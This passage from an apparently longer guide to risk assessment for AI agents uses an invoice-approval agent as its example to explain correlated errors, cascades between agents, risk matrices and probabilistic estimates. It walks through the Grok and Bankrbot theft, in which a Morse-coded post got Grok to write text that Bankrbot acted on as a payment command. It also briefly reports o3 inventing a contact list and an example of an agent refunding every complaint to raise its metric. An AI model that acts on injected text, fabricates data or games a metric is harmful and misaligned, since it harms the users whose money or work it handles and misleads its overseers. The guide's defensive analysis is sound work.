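If the bill includes value-added tax at 20%, the company should reclaim $150 in tax but reclaims $1,500. The accountant's comparison will not find this error, and neither will the monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement, because $9,000 did leave the account. Both checks show only that the company's records agree with each other, so someone has to look at the original invoice to see that they are wrong.

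The supplier record feeds the agent's mistake back into its later checks. Suppose the record stores each supplier's usual invoice size, and the agent uses it to decide whether a new amount looks odd. Next month, a bill for $8,000 from the same supplier will seem normal because the stored size now reflects the mistake.

Correcting the ledger does not correct the systems that have already read it. A clerk who reverses the entry in the second week still has to recover the payment, update the forecast and fix the supplier record separately. IMDA similarly notes that actions that trigger obligations, such as a contract or a sale, are harder to undo than the database entry itself. In this example, the most efficient place for a control is between the ledger and the payment run, where it has only a few hours to work but comes before all the effects that are hard to reverse.

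### When two checks miss the same error

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of wrong invoices. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of wrong invoices. Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from a weakness they share, such as difficulty with foreign number formats. The shared weakness makes both checks miss the same 2.5% of wrong invoices. Their remaining misses overlap by chance on about 0.06%, so both checks miss about 2.6% in total, roughly ten times the rate for independent misses.

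Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero when they are independent. The joint rate cannot exceed the miss rate of the better check. For example, with miss rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if the checks are independent and 5% if the weaker check also misses everything the better one misses.

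The next table assumes that 40 wrong invoices a month reach two checks that each miss 5%.

| Overlap between the checks | Both miss | Wrong invoices that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | About one every ten months |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 1.5% | About one every seven weeks |
| Half of the misses shared (correlation of about 0.49) | 2.6% | About one a month |
| All misses shared | 5% | Two a month |

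Adding a third check with the same shared weakness lowers the half-shared figure only from 2.56% to 2.50%. The company would do better to replace one of the checks with a cruder but unrelated one. If a warehouse clerk who compares bills with deliveries misses 20% of wrong invoices, and those misses are independent of the model's, the clerk and the model together miss 5% × 20% = 1%. That is less than half the 2.56% that the original pair missed, even though the clerk alone misses four times as many wrong invoices as the check the company removed.

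To measure the overlap, the company could put 200 invoices with planted errors through both checks on a copy of the system and count how many get past both. Independent checks would let through one or none in most such tests, while checks that share half their misses would let through about five.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The usual shortcut is to have one language model check another, but several studies suggest that both will often be wrong on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed substantially even when both were wrong, especially if they came from the same developer or were both accurate. Reid and colleagues report that this work covered more than 350 models, and that when two were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had four options, two wrong models would agree by chance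 only a third of the time.

The figure was even higher for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

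*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel provides about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide at most about 2.6.

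All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. Some of these items may not have a clear answer, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and drew a third of all the items from those on which people disagreed most. Most invoice totals have one right answer, so the company should expect its checks to share some errors, but not necessarily this many.

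Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all members of a larger group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, but calculations based on the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also proves that groups with identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations can fail together at different rates. A company with three or more checks should therefore count the errors that get past all of them instead of calculating the number from pairwise correlations.

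A common remedy is to buy the checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, using two methods to read from each model's internal activity whether it judged simple claims to be true. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from another family may be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of using a different family.

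Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated use of one model when the models were of similar quality. On this evidence, the company should choose its checking model first for accuracy on its own invoices and only then for being different from the model it checks. The company should also include at least one check that uses no language model.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An evaluator separately asks each model whether an invoice is for more than $1,000 and whether it is for $1,000 or less. A model that answers yes to both is wrong about one of them. If the agent and the checker both do this on the same invoice, they share an error. However, the test misses models whose wrong answers are consistent with each other. If both models read a $90 invoice as $9,000, they will answer yes to the first question and no to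 the second, as they would for a real $9,000 invoice. A clean result therefore does not show that the two checks are independent.

### Errors passing between agents

The results so far concern models that work separately. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that pass messages to one another. Groups of agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The study tested three models and six ways of arranging the agents, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. The researchers introduced errors either to every agent that read the shared material or to only one agent.

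Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared material, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In one arrangement built on a smaller model, an error given to every agent cut accuracy from 38% to 8%. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received an error.

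An error passed along a chain can be harmful when the receiving system has no other source to compare it with. When one agent received bad material, others could still work from the correct version, much as a clerk can look at the original invoice. The payment run has only the ledger, and most of the company's systems in the table above also lack a second source.

Yu and colleagues also disabled one agent in a group and tried to identify it. Picking the agent whose output had changed most succeeded 43% of the time. A method that first subtracted the changes each agent had inherited from earlier ones succeeded 77% of the time. An investigator at the company should likewise trace a fault backwards, because the department with the biggest discrepancy may only have inherited the fault from another department.

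Stored errors can be especially persistent. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The error spread even though the agents ran on different models. Labelling the file with its creator and sources might have prevented this.

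The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published an earlier guide to such problems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways in which groups of agents fail, even when one organisation controls all of them:

- An agent's error cascades through the others.
- Agents misunderstand or lose information that they pass on.
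- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents conform to a mistaken majority.
- Agents misjudge what other agents know or intend to do.
- Agents pursue goals that conflict.

In one of the guide's invented cases, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. In another, five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss a new scheme, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe. The cases explain the mechanisms well but are not evidence of how often such errors occur.

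Little such evidence has come from businesses yet. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted for their 2026 report seldom connected their agents on purpose. The agents could still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code, which is a good reason to include shared files in the first step of the map.

A retail example in the 2025 guide is harder to map because no agent makes an error. A sales agent correctly predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. An inventory agent orders a large stock while a pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying, and the company is left with full warehouses. A map that only traces wrong figures between systems would not show this problem.

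### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

A theft in May 2026 shows what can happen when one system treats another's text as a command. It involved Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an AI payment bot that reads posts on X and can send cryptocurrency in response. Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, according to Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer.

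CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which apparently expanded what the wallet could transfer. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified the token there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* states that the attacker reportedly sent it.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
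3. Grok translated the message into plain English in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send tokens.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a payment command and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's wallet.

The attacker's post is no longer online, so CryptoSlate could not check its exact wording. On this account, Grok did an ordinary task and Bankrbot carried out a clear request. The attacker never needed the wallet's private keys. The fault was in the connection between the two systems, because Bankrbot accepted text that anyone could get Grok to write as authorisation for a payment.

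Reported losses range from $150,000 to about $200,000. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. The AI Incident Database gives about $200,000, although one of the news reports it lists gives $150,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, gives two ranges, $150,000 to $200,000 and $155,000 to $180,000.

All three sources are consistent with a transfer of 3 billion tokens, so they probably disagree about the price. A total of $150,000 implies a price of 0.005 cents per token, 25% below the roughly 0.0067 cents implied by $200,000. ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, reports that the price temporarily fell by 40% as the attacker sold the tokens. Valuations from slightly different moments could therefore explain the whole range, though no source confirms this. The safest entry for a risk register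 is 3 billion tokens, worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 at the time.

0xDeployer said that the attacker had returned 80% of the money and that the remaining 20% would be discussed with the token's community. Some reports described the remainder, worth $30,000 to $40,000 at the prices above, as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation, so an assessor should not count on a similar result when rating severity.

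An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one model's output from steering another, but the developers did not carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger block. A company can guard against losing a control this way by recording the control for each link on its map of connected systems and testing it after every rewrite.

The theft also shows why the map has to include both the systems that read a system's output and the sources whose text it acts on. The people who ran Grok might not have thought to list a payment bot among the readers of its public replies, but Bankr's developers were much better placed to ask whose text their bot acted on. The invoice company should ask the same about its payment run, which will pay any invoice marked as approved in the ledger, regardless of who or what marked it.

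### Fault trees, event trees and STPA

Safety engineers have three established methods that add to a dependency map.

A fault tree works backwards from one bad outcome. For a company to pay too much, for example, the amount must be wrong and every check must miss it. The analyst then lists the possible causes of each part, such as a misread total or a supplier's typing error. The tree shows which combinations of causes are enough to produce the loss and lets the analyst calculate its probability. Analysts often wrongly treat checks as independent when building the tree. If they list the failures of two checks as separate causes, they will multiply 5% by 5%, so any weakness the checks share needs its own place in the tree.

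An event tree works forwards from one event and branches at each safeguard. Suppose the agent makes ten wrong approvals. A clerk catches 20% of them before the payment run, and a month-end comparison with supplier statements reveals half of the rest. The company then stops two payments, tries to recover four and never notices the other four. The event tree adds probabilities to the "who would notice" column of the map.

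Engineers have used both kinds of tree for automated vehicles, where they can trace what happens after a vehicle misses a pedestrian, including emergency braking and the driver's reaction. In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees much more speculatively, to model how a superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead of failure. The analyst draws who or what controls each process, then asks how each control action could be unsafe. For the action "approve an invoice", there are four possibilities:

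- The agent does not approve an invoice that the company owes.
- It approves one that the company does not owe.
- It approves at the wrong time, such as before the goods arrive.
- The approval lasts too long, for example after the supplier has cancelled the order.

This method can find problems that occur even when every part works as designed. In the games console example, the analyst would ask when a price rise is unsafe, and one answer is "while another agent is ordering stock based on the old price". The analyst could ask the same kind of question about Grok's reply and Bankrbot's transfer. Engineers have applied STPA to automated driving, and Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied it in 2023 to the development of text-to-image models.

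STPA takes longer than the other methods and does not produce a probability. For a company with one agent, the dependency map and a small event tree are probably enough. STPA becomes more useful when two agents can act on the same stock, money or customers.

### Where should the map stop?

One objection to dependency maps is that they have no natural end. A wrong invoice affects the cash forecast, the forecast affects a loan, the loan affects the bank, and the assessor could keep tracing effects through the whole economy. Mapping dependencies across an AI system's layers, from hardware to agents, is also an open research problem, according to *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the second Gradient Institute report, warns that interactions between agents create risks that no single organisation can fully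 see.

The company therefore needs a rule for stopping. The table tries five possible rules on the overpaid invoice and on the Grok theft.

| Stopping rule | The overpaid invoice | The Grok theft |
|---|---|---|
| At the organisation's edge | Leaves out the supplier and the tax authority | Grok's operators would have left out Bankrbot |
| After two links | Includes the forecast but not the loan | Includes the transfer |
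| When the loss is small | May leave out a single $8,100 error | Includes the transfer, if someone knows what the wallet holds |
| At an independent check that comes before any irreversible step | Continues past the ledger and the payment run, which do not check the amount | Continues, because nothing independent checked the command |
| When the next link would not change a rating, a control or an owner | Includes the loan only if the company borrows on the forecast | Includes Bankrbot, because the link needs a control |

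Stopping at the organisation's edge is the easiest of the five rules to apply but also the worst, because harm can occur beyond the edge, where the company has limited control. The edge is still useful for deciding what to do about a link. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The company can add a check to its own payment run and put terms in its contract with the monitoring service. If a stranger's agent reads its public web pages, the company can do little except limit what it publishes.

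A fixed number of links is arbitrary. It happens to work for the theft, but a third link can matter more than the first two. A minimum loss is more sensible if the company applies it to the total from a month's errors. The company might tolerate one overpayment of $8,100, but it would not tolerate a $5 tax error on each of 4,000 invoices, which would total $20,000.

The most defensible approach combines the last two rules. The assessor follows each path until it reaches a check that is independent of the original error and comes before anything irreversible. If there is no such check, the assessor continues until adding another link would not change any rating, control or owner. A check can be separate without being independent of the error. For example, the comparison with the bank statement is a separate check, but it would pass the $9,000 payment every time.

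This approach still relies on judgement, so two assessors could stop tracing a path in different places. They should record where they stopped and why, so that a colleague can continue tracing it when the facts change. For example, a path might end at a manager's spreadsheet when it is first assessed. If the company's bank later asks to see the cash forecast every month before it renews a loan, the path extends to the bank, which is now also relying on the agent's reading of a $900 bill.

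## Rating likelihood and severity

Once the company has written its scenarios and traced where each one leads, it has to decide which risks to deal with first. The usual method is to rate how likely each risk is and how severe the harm would be, then combine the two. Risk management standards allow ratings in words, as points on a scale, or as percentages and amounts of money, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The choice among these can change which of two risks ranks higher.

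### Five-point scales in the ARC framework

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, publishes a points-based method for agents. Khoo and colleagues call it the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. Each entry in its risk register combines an element of the system, a failure mode and a hazard, which here means the resulting impact. The element can be a component such as the model or its memory, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability, meaning something the agent can do by itself.

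Khoo and colleagues focus on capabilities because many tools give an agent the same power, and a list of tools would soon be out of date. The invoice agent's capabilities include "business transactions" and "file and data management". If hidden text in an invoice makes the agent approve that invoice, the element is file and data management, the failure mode is external manipulation and the hazard is fraud. GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems* gives an example with no attacker, in which a customer service agent refunds every complaint to raise its resolution rate.

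The team then rates each entry from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Impact depends on the field, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. Likelihood depends on factors such as how easily someone could reproduce the failure and how much access an attacker would need. The organisation sets a minimum score for each scale. A risk that reaches both minimums is "relevant" and needs controls. The team sets the other risks aside.

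Khoo and colleagues apply this to two hypothetical systems. One, called Researcher, searches the web and writes reports. The other, Vibe Coder, builds simple web apps for people who cannot program.

| System | Applicable risks | Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Relevant risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 38 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Vibe Coder | 48 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

For Researcher, prompt injection from malicious websites has an impact rating of 4 and a likelihood rating of 5. For Vibe Coder, the deletion of files or database tables has a likelihood rating of 4 but an impact rating of only 3, because the apps go to a test environment and not to real users.

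These counts illustrate the method but are not reliable. The draft register contains only 46 risks, fewer than the 48 counted for Vibe Coder. The ten relevant risks for Researcher include one that the paper's appendix rates 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and two whose numbers do not appear in the register. The register may have been renumbered between drafts. The paper also attributes Vibe Coder's longer list partly to its lower likelihood threshold, but lowering Researcher's threshold in the same way would have added nothing to its list. In the appendix, only one of Researcher's risks has a likelihood of exactly 3, and its impact is too low to count.

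The reasons behind the likelihood ratings are a larger concern. Prompt injection gets a 5 because people have demonstrated it in real cases and an attacker needs no access to the system. That is good evidence that the attack can work, but it is little help in estimating how many times a year someone will try it on a particular company.

### Testing the filter

Suppose the invoice company defines its severity scale in money and its likelihood scale in yearly probability. A figure on the boundary between two ratings gets the higher one.

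| Rating | Impact: loss from one event | Likelihood: chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | $10,000 to $100,000 | 1% to 10% |
| 4 | $100,000 to $1 million | 10% to 50% |
| 5 | Over $1 million | Over 50% |

Researcher's thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood exclude a 5% chance of losing $2 million, because its likelihood is rated only 3, but keep a 20% chance of losing $15,000. On average, the company would lose $100,000 a year from the excluded risk and $3,000 a year from the other.

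The company could lower the likelihood threshold to 1, but then every risk with an impact of 3 or more would pass, and the filter would remove very few risks. It could instead multiply the two ratings and keep any risk that scores at least 12. This would keep the $2 million loss, which scores 15, but would drop the same loss if its chance were 0.9%, because the score would fall to 10.

A better rule lowers the likelihood threshold as the impact rises. The company might require a likelihood of 4 for an impact of 3, 3 for an impact of 4, and no minimum for an impact of 5. But people can imagine any number of disasters, so the company should accept an impact rating of 5 only with a written scenario that shows how the loss would happen.

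None of these rules deals with small losses that happen often. Suppose the company receives 40 forged invoices a year for $8,000 each, and the agent fails to catch 5% of them. Each loss has an impact of 2, so assessors would drop the risk under every rule above. But the agent has a 60% chance of missing at least two in a year, which would cost $16,000 or more. Rated by the year's total, the same risk has an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 5, and assessors would keep it under every rule. The scale therefore has to specify whether assessors are rating a single event or a year's total.

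### The faults of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as a colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found four faults.

Matrices have poor resolution. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. On the company's scales, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a 9% chance of losing $90,000 both get 3 for impact and 3 for likelihood, although the expected losses are $100 and $8,100 a year.

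Risk matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. This is especially likely when the frequent risks are small and the rare ones are large, which Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, describes as quite common. Cox warns that a matrix can then do worse than chance. For example, suppose the company uses a grid that divides likelihood at 50% and loss at $50,000. A risk is green if it is low on both scales, amber if high on one and red if high on both.

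| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payments | 70% | $5,000 | $3,500 | Amber |
| Wrong tax rate | 40% | $35,000 | $14,000 | Green |
| Payments to a false supplier | 30% | $45,000 | $13,500 | Green |
| Leaked supplier details | 10% | $65,000 | $6,500 | Amber |

Each green risk is larger than either amber one, so a manager who dealt with the amber risks first would rank every green-amber pair wrongly, whereas choosing at random would rank about half of them correctly.

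The third fault Cox identifies is that the categories are a poor basis for deciding how to spend money. If a new check cut the share of forged invoices that the agent misses from 5% to 2.5%, the company would save $8,000 a year on average. The matrix would not show this benefit. A single forged invoice would still be rated 2 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because the chance of at least one loss would still be 64%.

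Finally, the inputs require subjective judgement, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. In a mild case, the ARC paper's appendix gives two ratings for the risk that Researcher's failures can't be audited because records are missing. One entry gives it an impact of 1 because logging is straightforward, which is a reason for a low likelihood. The other gives it an impact of 2 because the damage would stay mostly within the system.

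Published ratings can make this worse if a company copies them into its own register. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates 12 examples of agent failure, five as critical and seven as high. The paper calls these ratings "author-assigned illustrative assessments", not validated scores. They assume a typical high-stakes case and reflect the scope of the harm, whether it can be reversed, how autonomous the agent is and whether someone could detect the problem in time. The paper also puts managing financial accounts in a tier whose harms are "significant but recoverable". That may be true of a ledger entry, but a payment to a forger often can't be recovered. Khoo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the ARC framework empirically.

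### Why organisations keep using them

The UK government still uses a matrix even for serious national risks, plotting threats from pandemics to cyberattacks in its 2025 National Risk Register. Risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a quick way to get results in a workshop and a concise way to present complicated information, but admits that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

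Ratings are quick to assign, which helps when a company has 40 risks to sort in one afternoon. A clerk who could not estimate a probability may still know that duplicate invoices arrive every week and that nobody has ever tampered with the supplier list. If the clerk rates a risk 2 and an engineer rates it 5, the disagreement can reveal that they have different scenarios in mind.

Cox says matrices can still be used, but with caution and with an explanation of the judgements behind them. The invoice company should therefore define every rating in dollars and chance per year, and use the matrix only to choose which risks to study further. It should use other methods to compare two serious risks or decide whether a control is worth its price.

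### Expected loss

The simplest numerical method multiplies the frequency of an event by the share that gets past the controls and by the cost of each loss. For the forged invoices, the expected loss is 40 × 5% × $8,000 = $16,000 a year. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) has essentially the same structure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIR as the most mature attempt to quantify cybersecurity risk.

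In a rarer scenario, someone changes the bank details of many suppliers at once, and the company sends 200 payments of $8,000 to the wrong accounts before anyone notices. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is 1% × 200 × $8,000, which is also $16,000.

The two risks would feel very different to the people running the company. In 95% of years, the forged invoices would cost no more than $32,000, and if the agent missed all 40, they would cost $320,000. The diverted payments would cost nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1.6 million in the other. The chance of at least one $1.6 million loss over ten years is almost 10%.

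| Method | Forged invoices | Diverted payments | What a manager would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with thresholds of 3 and 4 | Impact 2, likelihood 5: dropped | Impact 5, likelihood 3: dropped | Neither needs a control |
| Ratings multiplied | 10 | 15 | Deal with diverted payments first |
| Expected yearly loss | $16,000 | $16,000 | Spend the same on each |
| Loss that 95% of years do not exceed | $32,000 | $0 | Only forged invoices matter |
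| Chance of losing over $1 million in a year | 0% | 1% | Only diverted payments could ruin the company |

The fourth row shows a risk that even a sophisticated report can miss. Analysts often summarise a risk by the loss in a bad year, such as the worst in 20, and that figure leaves out a loss that happens once in 100 years. The manager should ask for both the expected loss and the chance of a loss the company could not survive. If losing $1.6 million would bankrupt the company, it could reasonably pay more than the expected loss of $16,000 a year to remove the risk, through insurance or a limit on how much the agent can pay out.

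This requires the company to have decided how much loss it can tolerate. AI developers have had trouble with this step too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework 0% on whether it states a tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability, and 10% on a looser standard that combines written scenarios with probabilities.

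### Ranges and simulation

The $16,000 figure looks more certain than it is, because the company doesn't know that 40 forgeries will arrive or that the agent will miss 5% of them. It could instead ask several people to estimate ranges. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends consulting a varied panel, training its members to judge probabilities and using a formal procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Without these precautions, people can give too much weight to a recent, vivid incident.

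Suppose the panel is 90% confident that between 20 and 80 forgeries will arrive and, separately, 90% confident that the agent will miss between 2% and 12.5% of them. Multiplying the two low figures by $8,000 gives $3,200 a year, and multiplying the two high figures by $8,000 gives $80,000. But both inputs are unlikely to be at their worst together. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each result occurs.

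The lognormal curve, a common choice for such ranges, allows for a few very high values. With this curve, 90% of the results fall between about $5,000 and $50,000. The high values raise the average to about $20,400, above the original $16,000.

That calculation assumes that the number of forgeries is independent of the miss rate, but forgers who discover that the agent is easy to fool will probably send more invoices. If the two inputs rise and fall together completely, the 90% range widens to the full $3,200 to $80,000, and the average rises to about $25,800. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk assume independent inputs and that the assumption is rarely justified. They explain that it is common because the number of pairs of inputs that could be related grows quickly, from ten in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model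 with ten.

One way to include these relationships is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on the events before it. However, its probability tables can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex, and a standard network cannot represent loops like the one here, in which successful forgeries attract more forgers, who produce more successes. A small company would do better to run the simulation twice, once with independent inputs and once with linked ones, and see whether its decision changes.

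### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Ranges do not help much with events that have never happened, so engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for these, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees for this purpose. Jackson and colleagues consider the classical method a poor fit for AI without significant changes, because it assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail.

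*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of that method for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its connections to the world and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm, looking for harm both from the system's mistakes and from things it does well. They then estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

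Applied to the diverted payments, the calculation might be:

P(loss) = P(someone gains access to supplier records) × P(they change many accounts, given access) × P(nobody notices in time, given the changes)

If the three probabilities are 10%, 50% and 20%, multiplying them gives 1%. The separate estimates are easier to discuss than the 1% alone because different people can contribute to different steps. A security specialist can judge the first, and the company can investigate the third by staging a drill.

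Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid false precision. Most of their nine likelihood levels span a factor of ten, and their six severity levels run from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. This table handles rare disasters much better than the two-threshold filter. A globally catastrophic harm with odds between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million gets level 6, the same as a severe harm with odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

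The method is deliberately cautious. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they use the highest estimate as the final rating. The summary also shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios instead of the average. This prevents minor risks from obscuring a disastrous one, but a group with ten risks at level 4 gets the same summary rating as a group with one. Cautious estimates are also a poor basis for deciding whether a control is worth its cost, because they overstate what the control would save.

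The table is a risk matrix, so it shares some of the faults Cox found. The second severity level covers damage from $200 million to $7 billion. Combined with a tenfold band for likelihood, this means that risks in a single cell can differ by a factor of 350. The severity scale also starts far too high for the invoice company, because its lowest level begins at one death or $10 million in damage, well above even the $1.6 million loss. The company could adopt the step-by-step estimates but would need its own bands. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective, hard to validate and possibly not reproducible.

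### Can AI risks have honest probabilities?

Some people object that every number in such an assessment is a guess that looks like a measurement. The argument has four premises:

1. An honest probability requires a record of similar cases.
2. AI systems have few such records.
3. Models change so quickly that existing records go out of date.
4. Attackers adapt, so the past is a poor guide to what they will do next.

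It concludes that assessors should describe AI risks in words and leave out the numbers.

The first premise is too strong. In Bayesian statistics, a probability can express a degree of belief, which evidence then revises. Suppose an expert thinks the agent misses 5% of forgeries, but gives that opinion only the same weight as a test of 20 forgeries with one miss. The company then tests the agent on 100 forged invoices and finds two misses. The combined estimate is three misses in 120, or 2.5%. Some beliefs still take too long to check. If the real chance of the mass diversion were 5% a year instead of 1%, there would still be a 60% chance of ten years without one.

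The second premise is mostly right about catastrophes and new kinds of attack. Jackson and colleagues, who study catastrophic misuse and loss of control, find weaknesses in every available source. Benchmarks show whether a capability exists, not how often anyone will use it to cause harm. Incident reports are selective and often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts need data from the other two sources to give informed estimates. The premise is weaker for the invoice agent, which handles 48,000 invoices a year in a business where fraud long predates AI. Even there, the company's records contain only the forgeries that somebody noticed, so the company has to plant some to measure the miss rate.

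Changes in models are a reason to date estimates and update them. A new model may change the miss rate, but the number of forgeries that arrive and the amount on each invoice depend mainly on the forgers. A word like "unlikely" goes out of date just as fast as a percentage, and it is harder to notice when it has.

The fourth premise is the hardest to answer. Touzet and colleagues describe a phishing detector facing an attacker who has learned from 100 failures by the 101st attempt. Treating the attempts as independent would underestimate the risk. In the invoice company's case, suppose one forger sends all 40 invoices, tries a new format after each failure and repeats any format that works. If each new format has a 5% chance of working and a successful one never fails afterwards, the agent pays about 23 forged invoices on average instead of two. The expected loss rises from $16,000 to about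 $188,000.

An assessor can build this behaviour into the calculation, as the example does, but cannot tell from past data how quickly a real forger learns. The assessment should therefore give both figures and explain what would lead to the higher one. In this case, the company could prevent most of the difference between the two by investigating each forgery it discovers and searching for others in the same format.

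The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true, because a decision about a control implies a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a control costs $10,000 a year and would prevent the $1.6 million diversion. If the company rejects it as too expensive, it is acting as though the chance of the diversion were below about 0.6% a year, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of the control. The manager only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.6%, and people who can't agree on an exact probability may well agree on that.

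Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, even when their accuracy is doubtful. Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model is useful even before it contains numbers, because building it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. For the forged invoices, the company can reasonably record an expected loss with a range. For the mass diversion, it should record a broad band such as 0.1% to 5% a year, the three steps behind it, the largest possible loss and the name of the person who made the estimate.

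## Example: an agent approves fraudulent invoices

The most obvious way the invoice agent could lose its company money is by paying the wrong person. Criminals tricked clerks into doing this long before companies gave the job to AI systems, so the assessment starts with how the fraud works on people.

### How invoice fraud works

In an invoice or mandate scam, a customer tries to pay a genuine supplier, but a criminal persuades them to send the money to a different account. The criminal usually poses as the supplier and writes that its bank details have changed. Many criminals first break into an email account or intercept messages, so the request arrives during a real conversation about a real bill. A clerk who is expecting the invoice recognises the name and the amount, and changes the bank details in the supplier's record.

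The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, a trade body for banks, gives losses of £41.3 million from 2,305 such cases in 2025, the lowest figures UK Finance has reported. It separately counts CEO fraud, in which the criminal poses as an executive and demands an urgent payment.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Cases | Loss | Returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
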